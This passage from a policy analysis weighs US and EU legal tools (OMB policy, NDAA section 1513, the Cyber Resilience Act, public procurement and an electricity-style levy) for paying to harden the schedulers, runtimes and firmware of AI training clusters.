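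On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew the requirement for a common secure software attestation form. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) makes each agency's head responsible for the software and hardware on its network. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* quotes OMB as saying that the form had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also complained that the form had ignored insecure hardware, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies must still keep complete inventories of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. They may still use the form, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

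Upstream projects probably lost little, since the form had never directed money to them. The new approach has an advantage for high assurance, because an agency no longer has to wait for a rule that suits the whole government. An agency that runs Slurm on its supercomputers could ask NVIDIA for a verified access check in its next support contract. But an agency acting alone has less bargaining power, and a supplier may face a different demand from each agency.

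Other recent US measures are mostly advice or general purchasing policy. In July 2026 CISA published a guide that recommends ways for agencies to patch open-source software, assess its risks and take part in projects responsibly (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). On 1 October the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued a policy for AI contracts that officials can use immediately, before the formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A requirement for hardened cluster software could take the same quick route, but it may be as easy to withdraw as to adopt.

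### Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act

The US Congress has gone further for AI systems that the Pentagon buys. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for these systems and use defence purchasing rules to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover theft, tampering, disloyal staff and supply-chain weaknesses. It must give priority to the most capable AI systems, and its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for its most sensitive computers.

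The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon under a contract or other agreement. It covers the AI system and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". Its examples include source code, model weights and training data, but not schedulers, container runtimes or firmware. The quoted wording seems broad enough to cover all three, so the Pentagon could require a lab to secure the cluster on which it trained a model for military use. A lab that sells nothing to the Pentagon has no duties under the section.

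Congress also gave the Pentagon reasons to ask less of contractors, because officials must weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development and tailor it narrowly to the contractor's work. The section sets no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rule. It required only a progress report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The framework's plan must identify "resource requirements and funding mechanisms", but the section provides no money and does not mention upstream projects.

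The framework is supposed to extend existing Pentagon schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive information. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of a cybersecurity certification programme, almost certainly this one, after critics blamed its audits for driving suppliers away (iTnews, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, 2026). Kelly Loeffler, who runs the federal agency for small businesses, defended easing the rules as a way to reduce the burden on small contractors (Lim, *Kelly Loeffler defends easing defense contractor cyber rules*, 2026). That is a fair concern for a firm with 20 employees, but a company that can buy a $5 billion cluster can afford an audit. The Pentagon could keep strict rules for frontier AI while relaxing them for small suppliers.

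The section also leaves the choice of technical standard open. Even if the Pentagon chose the current SL5 draft, a contractor could follow it in full without paying for high assurance in the kernel, runtime or scheduler.

Outside defence contracts, the closest American rule is a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to do what they have published, but it sets no minimum level of security. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. A law that let a regulator test models and block dangerous ones would not secure the clusters where companies train them unless it also set rules for the clusters.

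### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that companies sell in the EU, wherever they make it. Manufacturers must assess each product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle new ones for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Regulators can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules.

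| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties begin |

A manufacturer is responsible for its whole product, including open-source parts that other people wrote, and must take reasonable care in choosing those parts. If it finds a vulnerability in one, it must tell the maintainer. If it writes a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. For example, a server maker that fixes a flaw in its copy of OpenBMC will no longer be allowed to keep the fix to itself.

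This rule brings only some private changes back to upstream projects, because it covers only fixes for vulnerabilities that somebody has found. A server maker that rewrites OpenBMC's login code in Rust as a precaution can still keep the new version private. The rule also does not require maintainers to accept a fix or manufacturers to pay for its review. If many manufacturers send fixes for the same flaw, the law could add to the many reports that maintainers already struggle to handle.

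Foundations have lighter duties than manufacturers. The act calls an organisation an "open-source software steward" if it provides lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use but does not sell that software itself. The Linux Foundation probably qualifies for Kubernetes and OpenBMC. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators cannot fine it. A company that earns money from its open-source software has the full duties of a manufacturer. NVIDIA sells support for Slurm, so it will probably count as Slurm's manufacturer.

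The act places hypervisors and container runtimes in a stricter class, for which an outside body normally has to assess the product. Manufacturers of open-source products in this class can do the assessment themselves if they publish their technical documentation. Publishing it would give users more to examine, though neither route requires a formal proof.

Voluntary attestations could bring maintainers some money. Article 25 lets the European Commission set up programmes in which someone checks an open-source component against the act's requirements. Manufacturers that use the component could pay for the check, because it would save each of them from examining the same code. The low budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware is about $2.2 million a year, which 40 manufacturers could cover by paying $55,000 each. The Commission promised in June 2026 to speed up these programmes.

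Free riding would return if everyone could rely on the published attestation. To prevent this, a foundation could give the supporting evidence only to companies that pay, as the Xen Project does with its safety documents. It would also have to make sure the fees went toward better code, because such money can easily end up paying for documents, as it did in the Orange Book evaluations.

### Does it reach a lab that builds its own cluster?

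EU product law mostly cannot make users pay. Its duties begin when a company supplies a product on the EU market as part of a business, and a lab that assembles a cluster for its own use isn't supplying it to anyone. The lab can write its own scheduler or change Slurm however it likes without becoming a manufacturer. The EU's cybersecurity rules for data-centre services, in the NIS2 directive, also exclude data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes.

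The act does reach the lab's suppliers. If the lab buys servers for a site in the EU, their maker is responsible for the BMC and host firmware. The main duties will apply to clusters bought before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. A server maker will probably not write separate firmware for Europe, so the act may improve the quality of firmware repairs almost everywhere, including in American clusters. It does much less for schedulers and runtimes that a lab downloads for free and adapts itself.

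### Europe as a buyer

The Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed in the EU's June 2026 package, would support open-source software by directing public bodies to prefer it in certain purchases. According to the European Commission, the law would also require them in some cases to judge bidders on factors besides price, including their contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. Cloud services would receive one of four "sovereignty assurance levels", based partly on cybersecurity and control of the software supply chain.

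Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) notes that the proposal would let the Commission buy cloud services on behalf of many public bodies. Joint purchasing would increase their bargaining power and reduce the need for every town council to employ its own experts. FSFE warns that the preference for open source applies mainly to public cloud and AI contracts and has loopholes.

Neither preference would necessarily make the software more secure. A public data centre could follow an open-source-first rule by replacing a closed scheduler with ordinary Slurm, without anyone checking Slurm's code. A contract would need to reward upstream security work directly, for example by giving bidders points for each engineer they assign to it. The Commission plans guidance on contracts for open-source alternatives that include prototypes and maintenance, and such a rule would fit well there.

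The AI Gigafactories offer Europe a better chance to avoid the Orange Book's mistake, because public money would help buy actual clusters. Plans from 2025 call for up to five sites. If each had 75,000 chips in eight-chip servers, the five would need about 47,000 servers. A surcharge of $800 per server would raise $37.5 million, enough to cover the $26 million for verified BMC firmware in the high budget. The sites would have to commit to the purchase together, and early enough for a supplier to finish the work before delivery.

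Open Future also wants the EU to find ways to make those who benefit most from shared software contribute to its upkeep. Purchasing rules do this poorly because public buyers pay while private users get the improved code for free. Under a levy, private users would pay too.

### The levy that pays for electricity standards

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At the time, reliability standards for utilities were mostly voluntary. In 2005 Congress allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to make standards compulsory and to appoint an organisation to write and enforce them. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that the industry had created decades earlier.

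NERC sends FERC a budget every year. Once FERC approves it, NERC and its regional bodies charge the companies that deliver electricity, generally in proportion to how much they deliver, and they pass the cost on to their customers. NERC's own budget is well over $100 million a year. If it collected $120 million on 4.6 billion megawatt-hours, roughly a year's electricity use in its territory, the charge would be 2.6 cents per megawatt-hour. A household using 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay 26 cents.

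Every utility has to pay NERC's levy, so none can free ride on its neighbours. But the levy mainly funds writing standards, checking compliance, studying the grid and sharing information about threats. Utilities buy the equipment they need to meet the standards separately. A similar levy for AI clusters would therefore pay for inspectors, and each lab would still have to harden its own copy of Slurm. It would make more sense for a software levy to fund the hardening itself, because a verified scheduler can protect every cluster that runs it, whereas a lock protects only one substation.

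Electricity is also easier to charge for than computing. Meters record how much people use, power lines cannot move abroad, and regulators usually let utilities recover the cost from customers. The levy on American phone companies that subsidises rural and low-income service applies to revenue from interstate and international calls. As people switched to services outside the levy, that revenue fell and the rate rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025. A levy on Slurm users would have the same weakness, since a lab could avoid it by changing schedulers.

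### An illustrative levy on data centres

Spending on AI data centres is a broader base for a levy and is harder to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that the liable companies spend a round $500 billion a year in total.

| Rate | Charge on a $5 billion cluster | Charge per $50,000 chip | Total raised each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | $150,000 | $1.50 | $15 million |
| 0.01% | $500,000 | $5 | $50 million |
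| 0.05% | $2.5 million | $25 | $250 million |

The lowest rate would roughly cover the high budget for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware. The middle rate would leave about $35 million a year, after covering that budget, for work on the Linux kernel or the training framework. If only seven operators had to pay, and each bought one $5 billion cluster every five years, the rate would have to be about 0.22% to cover the high budget, about 70 times the rate needed with the broader base.

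At these rates few companies would go to much trouble to avoid paying, since moving a $5 billion cluster abroad would save only $500,000. The levy could exempt each organisation's first $100 million of spending each year, so that universities and small firms would pay nothing. The tax authority could collect it from data centre owners, and cloud companies would pass it on to the labs that rent from them.

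The objections are more about fairness and side effects than about cost. A broad levy would make a bank pay for protection against attacks that only a frontier lab expects, much like the stranger in Nozick's example who gives people books they didn't want and then bills them. The bank would benefit somewhat from safer firmware, and $5 a chip is a small charge, but the levy's board would still need a good reason to spend the money on protection at the top of RAND's scale.

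Companies might also withdraw the engineers they now lend to open-source projects. If the levy raised $50 million and they reassigned 200 engineers who cost $280,000 each, the projects would lose $56 million worth of work and end up worse off. The law could let companies pay part of the levy in engineers' time. It should count only hours spent on tasks the board has chosen, so that companies can't relabel ordinary feature work as security.

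### The five tests applied to compulsion

A levy is best at raising enough money, because the government can set the rate to cover the cost of the work. Purchasing rules raise enough only if the orders are large and officials do not waive the requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act may lead manufacturers to spend far more than the high budget, but they will spread the money across thousands of products, and much of it will go to compliance.

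Laws generally last longer than grants. NERC has collected its charges for almost two decades, and the Cyber Resilience Act's support periods require manufacturers to plan years ahead. Purchasing policy is less dependable. The US government introduced its form for software suppliers in March 2024 and stopped requiring it less than two years later. A company that had hired verification experts to satisfy a similar rule could have lost its reason to employ them before they finished a proof.

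The main weakness of compulsion is that the officials enforcing it often lack the expertise to judge security work. They find it easier to check whether a document exists than whether a specification leaves out an attack, and suppliers soon learn to produce the document. A levy's board would have to hire experts or send the money to an organisation that already has them. The Cyber Resilience Act will at least give regulators better information. They can ask manufacturers for lists of the components in their products, and the European Commission wants to use these lists to find the software Europe depends on most.

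Whether a rule is neutral depends on who writes it. A requirement that names a result, such as a machine-checked proof of certain properties, treats AMD's and NVIDIA's products alike, unlike one that names an existing product. Europe's preference for European suppliers could exclude the best available code, although an open licence makes this less likely. Under a levy, the largest contributors would expect the most influence, so the law should limit how many board seats they can hold.

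Legal requirements can bind suppliers that no grant would persuade, including every server maker that sells in Europe. But the labs' own clusters are largely outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and section 1513 covers only companies that work for the Pentagon. A levy would make all the large operators pay, but it would not make any of them install the software it funded. Its board could spend part of the money on getting server makers to ship verified firmware by default, so that a lab would have to replace it deliberately to run anything weaker.
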